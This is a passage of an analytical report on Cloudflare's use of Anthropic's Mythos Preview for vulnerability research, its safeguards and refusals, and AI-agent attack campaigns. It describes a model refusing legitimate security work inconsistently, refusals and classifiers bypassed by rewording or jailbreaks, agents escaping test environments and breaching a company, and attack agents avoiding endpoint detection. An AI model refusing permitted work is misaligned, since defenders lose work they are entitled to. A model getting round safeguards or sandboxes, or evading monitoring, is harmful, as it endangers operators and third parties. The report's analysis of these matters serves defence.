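The ledger partly solves the problem of trust. For each finding, Anthropic writes a description of the bug, then publishes a *hash* of it, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the text from the hash. When Anthropic eventually releases the description, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text hasn't changed since Anthropic published the original hash.

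Publishing a hash of each finding prevents Anthropic from quietly rewriting the finding to match what maintainers later discovered. The hash doesn't show that the bug is real, and the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records. Cloudflare could also publish hashes of its 2,000 bugs, at almost no risk.

Outsiders may be able to check some of the open-source findings sooner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to apply a 30-day disclosure period to high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from January 2027. Overloaded maintainers would have less time to write a patch before attackers can read the details. The change would not make Cloudflare's figures easier to check, because most of its code is private and the company alone decides what to publish about it.

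## The model's refusals and the case for added safeguards

A scan can also miss a vulnerability because the model declines to look for it. Mythos Preview sometimes declined at Cloudflare, even though Cloudflare owned the code and Anthropic had supplied the model for this kind of work.

### Organic refusals and added safeguards

Cloudflare called these refusals *organic* because they came from the model's own behaviour. An *added safeguard* is a protection separate from that behaviour. The main kind is a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and stops the main model when something looks dangerous. A developer can tighten a classifier, or switch it off for selected customers, without changing the main model.

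Cloudflare also described the refusals as "emergent", which suggests, perhaps wrongly, that nobody planned them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about a later model, lists training a model to decline dangerous requests among the company's defences. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview the same way, some of the refusals at Cloudflare were intended behaviour that misfired, but a user can't tell that from outside.

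Anthropic deliberately left out the blocking safeguards. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), says that only trusted defenders had access, so classifiers did not block exchanges. The wording suggests that the classifiers still ran and flagged requests, but they were not what stopped Cloudflare's work.

Cloudflare named Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the public models with added safeguards. Anthropic noted in June that the older Opus 4.6 had no blocking safeguards against cyber misuse, so classifiers can't explain why it trailed Mythos Preview so badly at building exploits.

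### The two cases

In one case Cloudflare described, the model refused to do vulnerability research on a project, then agreed to do the same research on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write an exploit to demonstrate them. The model gave a different answer when Cloudflare framed that request differently. Even an identical request could have different outcomes in different runs, because a language model's output is partly random.

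The first case is hard to interpret because the model may have changed its answer by chance. A model that randomly refuses a request half the time will refuse and then accept it in a quarter of all pairs of attempts, even if nothing changes in between. Cloudflare did not report testing the request repeatedly under both conditions, so the change to the environment may not have mattered. But the work was equally legitimate both times, so its legitimacy can't have determined whether the model accepted.

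The second refusal is easier to defend. Mythos Preview did not consistently stick to finding bugs and refusing to exploit them, but a cautious model could reasonably do so, because a company has to know about a bug to fix it, whereas a working exploit is much more useful to an attacker.

Cloudflare gave only these two examples and didn't say how often the model refused.

### Cloudflare's argument

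Cloudflare found that the model itself refused some security work, even with no classifier blocking requests. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the model gave opposite answers to tasks with the same meaning. Cloudflare argued that these refusals can't be the whole safety boundary, because a boundary has to hold however a dangerous request is worded. It concluded that any frontier model with strong cyber abilities must have additional safeguards before its developer releases it to everyone.

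Two cases are enough to show that the refusals are not a complete barrier, because a single failure would show it. However, Cloudflare's requests were legitimate, so it saw the model sometimes refuse wrongly. It did not report how the model treats people who mean harm. The argument still has force, because a request for an exploit can look the same whoever sends it, and the model cannot reliably check who owns the code. But some attackers' requests will contain signs of bad intent, and the model may refuse those more reliably than it refused Cloudflare's.

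The conclusion also assumes that added safeguards are more consistent than the model's own refusals, but Cloudflare did not test whether they are. If they were no better, the same argument would be a reason to keep such models private. Anthropic had decided in April to withhold Mythos Preview until it had better safeguards, so Cloudflare's experience supported an existing policy.

### What inconsistent refusals cost defenders

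Dozens of hunters ran at once, so nobody could read every answer as it arrived. If a hunter refuses to examine a function, that function goes unchecked unless the harness detects the gap. The Gapfill stage can catch it if the hunter flags the function as not thoroughly covered. If a hunter refuses to write a proof, the finding has no working test, and an engineer may have to reproduce the bug by hand.

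Predictable refusals would be less of a problem. If the model never wrote exploits, for example, Cloudflare could give that job to another model or a person. Unpredictable refusals also make scans harder to compare, since a second scan may find more bugs only because the model refused less often.

Even if the model responded consistently to requests for exploits, it would either refuse defenders who need them or help attackers too. Anthropic therefore applied strict safeguards for the public and lighter ones for organisations it had vetted.

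### From no adequate safeguards to a public release

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Many were from industries that the first group of partners had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

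Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the strongest cyber tools. Because it can't invite that many one at a time, it planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply to use its models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had promised the programme in a footnote to the April launch and had started it by 22 May. According to Anthropic's support pages, the early programme was free, covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, and required customers to let Anthropic retain their data.

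On 2 June, Anthropic said it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, calling the safeguards robust enough for general release without explaining what had changed. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to Glasswing partners the same day with its cyber safeguards lifted.

Anthropic had clearly spent more than seven days building Fable 5's safeguards. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, and testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The 2 June post had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Anthropic said Fable 5's were strong but imprecise, so it seems to have settled for strength alone to release the model sooner.

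When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The classifiers block a lot of ordinary defensive work. Anthropic sorts security requests by how likely they are to be harmful. A request to build a chain of exploits is clearly harmful, while a request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous because either an attacker or a defender might make it. The classifiers block both, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers would block most of what Cloudflare did with Mythos Preview.

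Anthropic published some evidence that these safeguards are more reliable than the refusals Cloudflare saw. With the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, although nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. An outside partner then sent it harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known *jailbreaks* (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), and Fable 5 complied with none of them. This second test comes closer to testing the assumption in Cloudflare's argument, because it varied how requests were presented and checked whether the answers changed. But it covered only single requests, and Anthropic did not name the partner. In a short test, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

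### The export-control interruption

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, the US government banned foreign users from accessing them. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

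The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It objected that if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, AI companies could hardly release new ones.

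Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but its comparison with weaker models is a good argument that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is a weaker defence of the safeguards, which were supposed to block this behaviour, even if only as part of the safety margin, and failed to. Anthropic acknowledges that no single safeguard is perfect and relies on several layers, including monitoring for misuse. Cloudflare's point that organic refusals aren't a complete boundary on their own therefore applies to classifiers too.

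On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, some abroad.

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, by an amount Anthropic did not disclose.

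The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Jailbreaks would be rated on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily others could discover them. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion.

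### Later models and wider access

Anthropic has kept to the same arrangement since, releasing one model in a public and a restricted version:

| Release in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version | Access to the restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing at first |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Trusted access programmes |
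| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Verification programmes |

The restricted versions still have safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes those of Mythos 5.1 as designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The restricted models have also become cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

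In August, Anthropic added a way for business customers to use Mythos 5 without prompting it directly. They can have the model scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns findings and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when users can prompt a model directly and try to steer it. Claude Security suits a company that wants its code checked, but it would not have let Cloudflare build its own harness around the model.

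The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic extended the Cyber Verification Program to cover its Mythos models and divided it into three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's current support page, independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for Defense Access, while organisations that use Anthropic's API or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, as would Cloudflare if it is still a member.

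Verification removes or loosens the added safeguards, but not necessarily the model's own refusals, which were the only barrier Cloudflare faced in May. The model may therefore still refuse requests from a vetted security team.

### How much legitimate work the safeguards block

Anthropic's most precise figure is that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure covers all sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with security, and it includes triggers for biology and chemistry requests and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If 2% of sessions involved legitimate security work, the classifiers could have interrupted every one of them and the overall rate could still have been under 5%.

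Anthropic told Fortune (2026) at launch that some harmless requests might be blocked at first, and three days later it wrote that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". A defender without verification is therefore usually blocked, although "most" could mean 60% of requests or 95%.

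Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks in the same table, where the gap would probably be far larger, it lists only Mythos 5.2's scores.

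## What the test says about future attackers

Cloudflare tested security models partly to learn what attackers would soon be able to do. In its May post, it predicted that the same abilities that helped it find bugs in its own code would speed up attacks on every application on the internet if attackers had them. Anthropic's safeguards have no effect on attackers who use another company's model.

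The test involved no attackers, so it can't confirm this prediction by itself. Whether the prediction is right depends largely on how much Mythos Preview's success relied on advantages that only a defender has, and on whether attackers can get similarly capable models. Reports of real attacks since the summer provide a partial check.

### What Cloudflare expects

In its June post about its own defences, Cloudflare says it expects attackers who use models to follow the same steps as before, but faster and against more targets. They must still study the target, get in, move from one machine to others, secure a way to stay and take the data out. The time needed to find a flaw, chain it with others and write a proof of concept used to limit how quickly anyone could produce a working attack. Cloudflare says a frontier model does all three in a fraction of that time.

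Cloudflare also said that a model can quickly find easy targets on the open web, but that against a well-defended one it has to keep probing and adapting, and is often easier for defenders to notice than a careful person would be. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks couldn't show how much this matters because they had no active defenders.

One of the three concerns in the post is the *speed of discovery*. Cloudflare worries most about the period when an attacker knows of a flaw and defenders don't. It told companies that weren't running these models on their own code to assume that somebody else was. That assumption is sensible for open-source code but too strong for private code, which outsiders can't scan unless they steal it.

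A model can write thousands of variations of one exploit, but many of them share a recognisable pattern, so a rule that blocks one of these will block the rest. Adaptation is more dangerous than volume. A model that knows a web application firewall is in the way can learn what the firewall blocks and rewrite its request until it gets through.

Cloudflare's remaining concern is how far an attacker can get with one stolen identity or password before something stops them. This was a problem long before AI, and scanning source code does not test it. The AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack is better evidence because it required the model to move across several machines.

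### What an outside attacker lacks

Cloudflare had several advantages that an outsider would not have, but some of them disappear when the target is open-source code:

| | Cloudflare scanning its own code | Outsider attacking Cloudflare's service | Outsider studying an open-source library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes | Only what Cloudflare has published | Yes |
| Can build and crash the program in private | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
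| Knows how live services use the code | Yes | Must work it out | Must work it out for each target |
| Permission to test | Yes | No | Yes, on a private copy |
| Model without added safeguards | Yes | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Having the source code matters most for the kind of work Cloudflare described. Cloudflare's hunters can crash a program repeatedly in a scratch directory. An outsider without the source mostly has to send requests to the live service and see what comes back, and any of those requests might alert the defender.

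Not having Cloudflare's source code may hinder attackers less than expected. On XBOW's benchmark of web applications, Mythos Preview did worse without the live site, which attackers can always access, than without the source code. However, those applications were open-source and had known flaws, and Cloudflare's private code may be much harder to understand from outside.

A defender also knows how the code is used. Cloudflare's agents could trace a flaw in a library through every program that depended on it, then consult the company's configuration and internal wiki. When Cloudflare scans customers' code, it can see which parts of a site are active, how much traffic they get and which firewall rules protect them. Without this information, an outsider may spend days on a flaw that no request can reach.

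Money is a smaller difference between attackers and defenders. The scan by Galea Curmi and Wilde cost about $108 with GPT-5.5, which a lone criminal could afford. Using the strongest model for everything could cost far more. ThreatCluster's *Cloudflare Automates Security with AI, Phases Out Third-Party Tools* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Cloudflare sorts incoming bug reports with Claude Sonnet for $58 a month, compared with $200,000 for Mythos. If those figures are roughly right, attackers also have good reason to use cheaper models wherever those are good enough.

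Cloudflare got a model without added safeguards because it had permission, so permission matters even to attackers who ignore the law. An attacker using Anthropic's public models would run into classifiers that block most cyber work. Attackers can avoid these classifiers by downloading and running an open-weight model, although the model itself may still refuse some requests.

Attackers also have an easier goal than Cloudflare, which wants to find every serious flaw. A single run of Cloudflare's early audit skill found only about half of what repeated runs found. An attacker can stop at the first useful flaw and never has to write a patch. Different models also find different bugs, so an attacker using another model might find one that Cloudflare's scans missed.

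Open-source libraries remove much of the defender's advantage. Anyone can download one, build it and test it in private, and a single flaw may affect thousands of companies. Cloudflare adds that not every bug in a library is exploitable. But when a flaw is real and reachable, a model may produce working proofs before the library's users can all check whether they are affected.

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings from its scan of open-source software to maintainers, and it knew of patches for only 629. An attacker with a similar model could rediscover some of the rest, though many would be useless, as most of the findings at curl were. Even so, Cloudflare's prediction is much better supported for open-source code than for private code.

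### A test from the attacker's side

Cloudflare later ran a test closer to an outsider's position. *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026), published on 29 September, describes a tester that sent attack requests to the company's web application firewall and changed them based on what the firewall had blocked or let through. Cloudflare ran the tester against a staging system, a separate environment for testing, using six categories of attack. The tester found gaps in detection that Cloudflare considered worth fixing.

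The test supports the claim that adaptation is a bigger threat than volume. Cloudflare said the method helped it explore variations that a fixed set of test requests might miss. The tester also relied on information that outsiders can often get, since a sender can usually tell whether a website has blocked a request.

A request that gets past the firewall does harm only if the application behind it has a flaw that the request can exploit. The tester also had permission to keep trying, while an attacker on the live network would face Cloudflare's systems for spotting automated traffic. The result therefore shows that AI can find holes in one layer of Cloudflare's defences, not that it can defeat them as a whole.

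### Have other companies caught up?

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Cyberattacks could then become much more frequent and less predictable. The forecast period began on 2 December 2026 and ends in June 2027, so it is too early to say the forecast failed.

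OpenAI was already close when Anthropic made the forecast. GPT-5.5 had matched the early version of Mythos Preview, but not the later one, on the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. By then, at least one rival had some of the abilities that had made Mythos Preview alarming in April.

Cloudflare's September service for customers runs on OpenAI's Daybreak models for cyber defence, according to eSecurity Planet's *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight*. This shows that a company with experience of Mythos Preview considered OpenAI's models good enough for similar work. Price or availability may have influenced the choice, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are equally strong.

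However, OpenAI is only one rival, not "many", and it also puts safeguards on its public models. The evidence is much weaker for the most worrying part of Anthropic's forecast, that companies might release such models without safeguards. But the attackers described next did not need to wait for such a release.

### Attacks with AI agents

Most of the detailed reports from autumn 2026 concern one program, ARTEX. A user called Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*). The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX is a harness, like Cloudflare's, but its agents attack running systems instead of reading source code. Its developer intended it for authorised security testing, but attackers were using it within weeks.

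On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported a campaign in which attackers stole data. ARTEX's developer denied involvement and closed the source code. By then the project had more than 12,000 forks (copies that other people can keep and change), and renamed versions are still circulating.

Two weeks later, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described an attack that began at ConnectWise, a supplier whose products include a cloud backup service. Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to speed up its compromise of the company. According to Zorz, the group also tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas in a cloud service. This illustrates Cloudflare's concern about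 damage after a breach, because access to one supplier can give attackers access to its customers.

Another group linked to China, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX for espionage. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group ran ARTEX with the Chinese model DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. According to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of these organisations, and at least twelve more faced scans for login details and *password spraying*, which means trying common passwords on many accounts. The victims included two Latin American foreign ministries.

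In some cases the agents didn't need to find a bug. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who had agents search GitHub for programs' credentials that developers had published by mistake. The agents then used them to enter the organisations' systems. Zorz reports that one agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes.

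Criminals as well as spies have started using ARTEX. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) says that Storm-3358, a financially motivated group, began using it against financial organisations in October. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that had abused it by 25 November, including Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft links to China, and Onyx Sleet, which it links to North Korea.

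Other tools like ARTEX exist. The security company Kaspersky found Chinese-linked attackers using a similar platform, CyberStrikeAI, according to Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CyberStrikeAI's maker withdrew the open-source version after the abuse, but independent copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Hadrian, a company that sells security testing, had counted 70 open-source AI tools for penetration testing by March (*The AI offensive security boom*, 2026). Withdrawing one tool after its release therefore does little to keep such tools from attackers.

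An attack can happen by accident. A researcher was using ARTEX to run security benchmarks when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a developer tools company. WorkOS confirmed the breach and admitted its own security failings. It then blocked internet access to its internally developed tools and began using ARTEX to test its own systems.

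Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators*, published on 13 November 2026, described platforms like ARTEX as increasingly powerful and said they enable effective attacks on exposed infrastructure. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond*, published the same day, warned that these platforms lower the skill an attacker needs and speed up intrusions. Cloudflare's emphasis on exposed systems fits its earlier expectation that models would attack easy targets first.

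### How much did the AI add?

These attacks support Cloudflare's prediction about speed. CrowdStrike measured over 1,500 commands an hour in the Vapor Panda campaign, more than 37 times a person's pace, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). The comparison probably overstates the benefit to attackers, because an agent may issue many commands that achieve nothing, while a skilled person may need only a few.

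It is less clear that AI let the attackers do anything new. Microsoft wrote that the six groups used ARTEX "to accelerate their existing workflows", and KIberblick reports that Vapor Panda probably wanted more access in less time for the same kind of espionage. Password spraying is also much older than language models. But Microsoft's list of uses includes exploiting web applications, so software flaws played some part.

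Mythos Preview impressed Cloudflare by finding unknown flaws in source code and turning them into exploits. The best-documented AI-assisted attacks relied heavily on leaked secrets and guessed passwords instead. Those attacks strongly support the claim that AI speeds up attackers, but they are poor evidence that attackers already use it to find and exploit unknown flaws as Mythos Preview did.

Cloudflare's results also suggest that an attacker can achieve a lot without Mythos Preview. Trent (2026) writes in *ARTEX at Scale* that Vapor Panda relied primarily on DeepSeek and also used a second model, which nobody has identified. That model may have done the hardest work. But much of the campaign's scale probably came from ARTEX, which coordinated many agents at once. Cloudflare's harness similarly made its models more productive.

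Trent describes a human operator who still directed the agents, and Zorz reports that the operator steered them at key decisions. The agents also needed a lot of computing, using about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in one intrusion. At Mythos Preview's price of $25 per million input tokens, that would cost $35,000 before any discounts. A state can easily pay this, but it would deter many ordinary criminals, which is another reason for attackers to prefer cheaper models.

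The success rate is hard to judge. CrowdStrike confirmed nine intrusions among more than 200 targets, which is under 5%, but the true number could be higher because it could only confirm the intrusions it could see. For a group that wants diplomatic secrets, getting into two foreign ministries in 11 days is a serious success, however many other attempts failed.

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection, which is a fair reason for scepticism. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news story based on it cites confirmation from a government or a victim. But CrowdStrike had unusually direct evidence, because it recovered transcripts of the agents' work from the attackers' control server, which was intermittently exposed.

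That piece of luck also shows why the public evidence is likely to be incomplete. More careful attackers would not leave their transcripts where others can read them, and no one can tell from an exploit whether a person or a model found the flaw behind it. Attackers could therefore be using AI to find new vulnerabilities without anyone outside knowing. According to Trent, for most of 2026 the evidence of attacks by AI agents was mainly laboratory work and accounts of single intrusions.

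Trent's account also complicates Cloudflare's point about noise, because the agents deliberately avoided computers running endpoint detection software, which watches for signs of an attack. Thousands of commands still leave traces, but defenders can't rely on those traces being on monitored computers.

### From disclosure to attack

If AI speeds up the writing of exploits, attacks should begin sooner after a flaw becomes public, though some attackers were already very fast. React2Shell, a serious flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use, became public in late 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Cloudflare observed more than a billion attempts to exploit it in the first 11 days. Most of these were presumably automated, and one scanner can send millions of requests, so the total is a poor measure of how many attackers there were or how often they succeeded.

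Attacks don't always follow so quickly, even now. In October 2026, CrowdStrike judged that attackers probably wouldn't exploit another flaw, PHP2Shell, widely right away, because of obstacles to turning it into a usable attack. The difference between these two cases may have more to do with the flaws themselves than with any change in attackers' tools.

Two cases can't establish a trend. A better test would take flaws of similar difficulty and compare the typical time from disclosure to the first known attack before and after models like Mythos Preview became common. Even that would leave out the attacks Cloudflare fears most, in which the attacker finds the flaw before any defender knows it exists.

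## Faster patches and defences that limit damage

If attackers need less time to turn a published flaw into an attack, defenders have reason to patch sooner. Cloudflare wrote in May that other heads of security had reacted to Mythos Preview mainly by talking about speed. More than one team had set a two-hour limit for getting a patch into production after a CVE is published. Cloudflare expects many teams to spend a lot of time and money before they learn that speed isn't enough.

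### The two-hour limit

Cloudflare's main objection concerns *regression tests*, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. If a company's regression tests take a day, its engineers can meet a two-hour limit only by skipping them. Cloudflare added that the bugs a team ships when it skips these tests tend to be worse than the bugs it was trying to fix.

The arithmetic is right, but the length of the tests isn't fixed. Tests that take 24 hours on one machine might take little more than an hour on 24 machines if they don't depend on one another. Cloudflare gave no data for its claim about worse bugs, and the claim can't be true in every case. When attackers are using a flaw to steal customers' data, a company may reasonably risk breaking a page or two to stop them.

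Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) describe the same trade-off in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST. Patching sooner gives attackers less time but makes disruption more likely, while longer testing does the opposite and may still miss problems. They favour patching more strongly than Cloudflare does, because a company can largely control disruption from a patch but not from an attacker. For example, it can install the patch at a quiet hour and remove it if something breaks.

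Some teams can't meet a two-hour limit however they test, because the developer of the faulty software may not release a patch until days, weeks or months after the flaw becomes public. Most of the bugs in Cloudflare's private code also never get a CVE, so a time limit that starts with one doesn't apply to them.

Four days after Cloudflare's post, Anthropic gave seemingly opposite advice. It told developers to shorten their patch cycles and organisations that run the software to test and deploy patches faster. The serious bugs that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to patch, and users then had to install the patches.

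However, Anthropic was advising organisations to test faster, not to stop testing. It also recommended measures that help without "depending on any single patch landing in time", such as stricter default settings, detailed logs and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Cloudflare wants companies to be able to send a fix everywhere at once. Both companies therefore want faster patches and defences that work before a patch arrives, but they differ mainly over which deserves more effort.

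The answer depends on how quickly an organisation patches now. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. Paubox, which sells secure email, reports that the median time to fully fix one of these flaws has risen to 43 days, and that organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. An organisation that takes 43 days can probably save several weeks without skipping any tests. Cloudflare's warning matters more for the few that already patch within a day or so.

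### When a model writes the patch

A model can write a patch in minutes, which should save some time. When Cloudflare tried this, a few of the patches it released fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare did not say how many patches worked, what broke or whether customers noticed. Mythos Preview may not have written the patches, since Cloudflare attributed them in June to "an AI coding assistant".

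In the earlier example of the name-formatting library, for instance, a model could fix the missing length check by cutting every name to 50 characters. That would remove the overflow, but a program that uses the library to look up customers by full name could no longer find anyone whose name is longer than that.

By 18 June, Cloudflare had an automated *Fixer* with stricter rules. It starts from the patch and the test that the hunter submitted with its finding, and rewrites both to match the repository's style. It then runs the test, which should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. In the example, the test would submit a 51-character name and check that the neighbouring memory stays the same. If the test still fails after the patch, or a wider run shows that something else has broken, the Fixer blocks the change and alerts a person. It never merges a patch into the main version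 of the code by itself, and an engineer has to review every one.

These rules only partly solve the original problem. The Fixer runs just the affected test, or the full set if it can't isolate that test. The patch that cuts names to 50 characters would pass, because the test doesn't look up any customers. The reviewer, or the tests before the next release, would have to catch the mistake. Reviewers have good reason to be careful, since one fix that Anthropic's scanner suggested to curl would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

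Cloudflare calls the Fixer the youngest and slowest part of its system, and says the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to reviewing and releasing fixes. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas fixes to open-source software usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic did not report how many of these patches caused new problems.

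### One repository, from scan to production

Cloudflare's June post includes an example of a single pass over a typical repository of about 30,000 lines:

| Step | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the code | 3–4 hours | About 100 findings |
| Merge duplicates and judge the rest | Up to 3 hours | 80 distinct bugs |
| Write and test the fixes | About 6.7 hours | 80 proposed patches |
| Review and release the urgent fixes | 5 days | About 10 bugs fixed in production |
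| Release the other fixes | 15–20 days | About 70 bugs fixed in production |

The 6.7 hours come from 80 fixes at five minutes each. The three automated steps total 12.7 to 13.7 hours, which Cloudflare reports as approximately 14. Cloudflare called the example realistic but did not say how many repositories the example was based on or how much they varied.

Even for an urgent bug, the automated work takes at most about 12% of the time between the start of the scan and the fix. A Fixer that worked twice as fast would save a little over three hours out of five days. People need much of the remaining time. If an engineer spent half an hour reviewing each patch (an invented figure), all 80 would take a 40-hour week.

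Cloudflare also spreads the releases out, because putting 80 patches into production at once would break things. Releasing them in small groups means engineers have fewer patches to check if something fails.

The two-hour and five-day figures measure different things. The two hours start when everyone, including attackers, learns of a flaw, while Cloudflare's five days apply to flaws it found itself, which attackers may not know about. Cloudflare did not say in its posts about the test how quickly it patches newly published flaws in the open-source software it uses.

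### Defences around the bug

Cloudflare's alternative is to make each bug less dangerous, so that a company has more time to patch it. The May post recommends defences in front of a program that keep attackers from reaching the bug, a design in which a flaw in one part doesn't give access to the others, and the ability to send a fix to every machine at the same time.

Suppose the public sign-up page has the length error. A filter in front of the page could reject any name longer than 50 characters, so nobody outside could trigger the overflow. If a request got through anyway, the attacker would gain little as long as the page had no access to the customer database. Once the patch was ready, one release would update every copy of the page, so there would be no need to wait for each team to install it.

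A firewall rule like the one in this example is usually faster than a patch because it doesn't change the program. Engineers must still check that it doesn't block legitimate visitors, but they can withdraw it quickly if it does. Cloudflare's standard has been to have a rule running within 12 hours of a new proof of concept. Deploying a finished rule to its whole network takes less than 30 seconds, so nearly all of the 12 hours is for understanding the attack and writing and checking the rule.

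Cloudflare now considers 12 hours too slow and wants detection in place before anyone publishes the flaw. It therefore cares about speed as much as the teams it criticised, but seeks it in the firewall, where a mistake is easier to undo. With React2Shell, Cloudflare had a rule in place hours before the official advisory, which it says its relationships sometimes allow. Such early warning depends on somebody friendly finding the flaw first, but Cloudflare worries most about flaws that attackers find first.

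Sending a fix everywhere at once is the riskiest part of the advice. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 showed how far one mistake can spread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests *canary deployment*, in which a company installs an update on a few machines and watches them before continuing, according to Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC’s Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024). A faulty fix then affects only those machines. A company should be able to reach every machine quickly, but starting with a few is safer, except perhaps when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

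### What each layer stops

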